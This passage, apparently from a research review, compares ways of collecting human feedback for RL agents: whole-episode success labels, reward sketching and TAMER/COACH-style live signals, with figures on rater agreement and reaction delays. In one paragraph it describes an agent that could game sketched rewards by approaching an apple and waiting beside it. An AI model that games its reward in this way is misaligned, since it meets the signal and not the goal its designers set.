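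### One label for a whole episode

Two years earlier, DeepMind researchers had used whole-episode labels in a similar environment. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Interactive Agents Group, 2020), episodes lasted up to two minutes and usually contained a single instruction. Raters skipped through each recording and labelled it a success or a failure. For successes, they also marked the moment when the agent first succeeded.

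A single success-or-failure label suits an episode with one short task, but it becomes ambiguous when the episode contains several. In the live sessions of 2022, setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode. If an agent follows two of four instructions, neither "success" nor "failure" describes the episode well, whereas event marks can record each result separately.

Even for a single task, raters sometimes disagreed. For episodes with human solvers, 88 per cent of individual labels matched the majority label. This overstates the agreement somewhat, because each label was itself counted in the majority vote.

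The amount of information in a success label depends on how often the agent succeeds. When people played both roles, raters labelled 93 per cent of the instruction-following episodes as successes, so a label provided an average of only 0.36 bits. The Interactive Agents Group's best agent succeeded in 57 per cent of episodes, which raises the average to 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of one. For an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average would be about 0.01 bits, and the group points out that a rater would need to see about 1,000 attempts before finding a success. Marks for partial progress can give such an agent useful feedback much earlier, provided it makes some progress.

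The group also trained a network on recordings of people to predict the labels. Its accuracy was measured as the average of the percentages of successes and failures it identified correctly, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The network scored 82 per cent on human episodes but only 62 per cent on episodes by the group's best agent, compared with about 90 per cent for additional human raters. The human recordings contained few failures, and agents probably fail in different ways from people. The network could still distinguish better agents from worse ones, and the group used it for evaluation instead of as a reward. By 2022, the group was also collecting marks on agents' recordings, which gave the reward model examples of the mistakes it had to recognise.

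### Drawing a curve over the video

Raters can also judge every moment of a recording by drawing a curve of the agent's progress. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) introduced this method, called reward sketching, for real robots in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. As annotators moved through a video of a robot arm, they drew a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the arm was to completing its task. They used a band at the top of the scale for moments when the task was complete.

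One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The recordings lasted 20 seconds and contained 200 steps, so a sketch could take a minute or less. For each of three tasks, the researchers used between 585 and 1,201 sketched episodes, trained a reward model on most of them, and applied it to their much larger archive of unlabelled robot video. Under normal conditions, an agent trained on this archive lifted a block in 80 per cent of attempts and stacked one block on another in 60 per cent.

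Annotators largely agreed about which moments in a recording were better, but they used the scale differently. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the model on the order of frames within an episode instead of the values annotators drew. If an annotator's curve was more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, they penalized the model unless it scored that frame at least 0.1 higher. Suppose an annotator draws 0.3 for one frame and 0.6 for a later one, and the model scores them 0.5 and 0.55. The order is right, but the gap is 0.05 too small, which adds 0.05 to the penalty. Another part of the penalty trains the model to separate successful frames from unsuccessful ones.

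Like the Playhouse method, sketching compares moments within one recording, so a generous annotator and a strict one can give the same training signal. It also covers the cases that the Playhouse method skips. For example, if the curve is at 0.7 at 30 seconds and 0.4 at 80 seconds, the agent ended up worse off, even if it made some progress in between.

The annotator must be able to judge how far along the task is at any moment. Cabi and colleagues note that this would be hard for tasks where speed matters or for repeated movements such as walking. A walking robot repeats the same positions, so no frame is closer to the goal than the one before it. Raters in 2017 could still compare short clips of walking robots, because a clip shows the movement over time.

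Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried reward sketching in a setting closer to a video game. Their agent had to eat up to three apples without falling off the edge of an arena or, in another version, touching dangerous blocks. Contractors sketched rewards for 50-frame clips, giving higher values when the agent was closer to an apple and negative values when it was near danger. A network trained to imitate the game generated the clips, so contractors could judge falls without the agent having to fall in the game itself.

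The agent trained on sketches ate two apples per episode on average in the cliff version. The researchers trained another agent on sparse labels, which marked frames as good when the agent ate an apple, unsafe when it was near danger, and neutral otherwise. That agent ate barely one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 first-round recordings showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few examples of success. A sketch, by contrast, contains useful information whenever the agent moves towards or away from an apple.

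This is a reason for caution about sparse labels, but it doesn't directly test event marks. Raters in the Playhouse also marked steps towards the goal, and the agent there was already competent. Marks for approaching an apple might have closed some of the gap.

Sketching took much longer here than in the robot study. One contractor spent eight hours on the first 500 sketches, or 58 seconds each, although Rahtz and colleagues report about 90 seconds elsewhere. At the game's speed, 50 frames last less than a second. In a minute, a rater could have compared about 15 pairs of Atari clips.

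The sketches also needed correcting before they could serve as rewards. Because the curve showed how close the agent was to an apple, an agent could have collected the most reward by walking up to one and staying there. The researchers added a large bonus when the predicted reward was high and then dropped suddenly, which usually meant the apple had been eaten. Rewarding changes in the curve, as in the Playhouse, would have removed the reward for waiting, but it would also have penalised eating the apple because the curve falls when the apple disappears.

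### Pressing a button while the agent plays

Raters working from recordings can go back to the right frame, but a trainer watching the agent live has to react in time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the trainer's usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in that study chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it would have taken 6 to 24 more actions before the trainer's signal arrived.

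Ignoring the delay can make the feedback useless. In a maze experiment from *DQN-TAMER* (2018), adding human feedback directly to the ordinary reward helped the agent when the feedback was immediate, but when it was delayed, the agent did no better than one that received none.

TAMER, a method that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, spreads each signal over several recent actions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the idea drew on research into how quickly people respond in visual search tasks. A probability distribution $f_{\text{delay}}$ describes how long trainers take to react. If an action lasted from $t_s$ to $t_e$ and the signal came at $t_f$, the action receives the weight

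$$
w = \int_{t_f - t_e}^{t_f - t_s} f_{\text{delay}}(t)\,dt,
$$

which is the probability that the trainer meant the signal for that action.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to agents that learn from screen images and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The researchers assumed that any feedback delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. At about 20 steps a second, each signal therefore affected 76 actions equally. Nine trainers each gave feedback for 15 minutes, typically sending about 1,000 signals, or roughly one a second. On average, the agents were outscoring their trainers after seven minutes.

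The researchers also tried the distribution that Knox and Stone suggested, a curve with an average delay of 0.56 seconds, and got worse results. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before responding, so their delay depended more on how long the game took to show whether an action had worked than on their reflexes. Their signals came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Delays in that range have a probability of only 0.6 per cent under the shorter curve, compared with 53 per cent under the wider one. The comparison is small, with eight people testing the shorter curve and nine testing the wider one, but the explanation is convincing.

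Raters who can rewind a recording can correct for their own reaction time, but there is still a delay in the game between an action and its result. In bowling, for example, a rater could mark either the throw or the falling pins. The Playhouse examples include many visible results, such as a duck on a shelf.

The two versions of TAMER also divide credit differently. In the original, the weighted sum of the predicted rewards in the window has to match the trainer's signal. If the signal is 1 and two actions each have a weight of 0.5, predictions of 2 and 0 fit as well as 1 and 1, much as a clip's total reward can't show which step produced it. Warnell and colleagues instead train each action's prediction to match the signal separately, which favours 1 and 1. This removes the ambiguity, but an action that happened near a good one gets the same credit until other signals correct it.

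COACH, developed by MacGlashan and colleagues, shifts each signal back by a fixed number of steps instead of a probability distribution over delays. It also keeps a fading record of earlier actions, so one signal can affect a whole sequence. The original version used a shift of six steps, or 0.2 seconds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues applied a later version to Minecraft with much longer steps. They found that a shift of one step, just over a second, worked for their trainers. The right correction therefore depends on the task and the trainers as well as the speed of the game.

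The meaning of a signal can also change as the agent learns. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking through certain areas. The dog behaved badly, passably or well for the first two rounds, then always took the same passable route in the third. On a scale from −50 to 50, feedback on the first step of that route averaged 9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen a passable one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. People were judging the step against what they expected, so the same action could receive praise or punishment.

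COACH treats a signal as a judgment of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's usual behaviour, whereas the Playhouse model treats marks as changes in progress towards a goal, whoever is playing. The Playhouse raters watched both skilled people and fallible agents, and might have praised an agent for a step they would hardly notice from a person. The instructions tied marks to the setter's request, which should have made standards more consistent, but raters still had to decide which steps deserved a mark.
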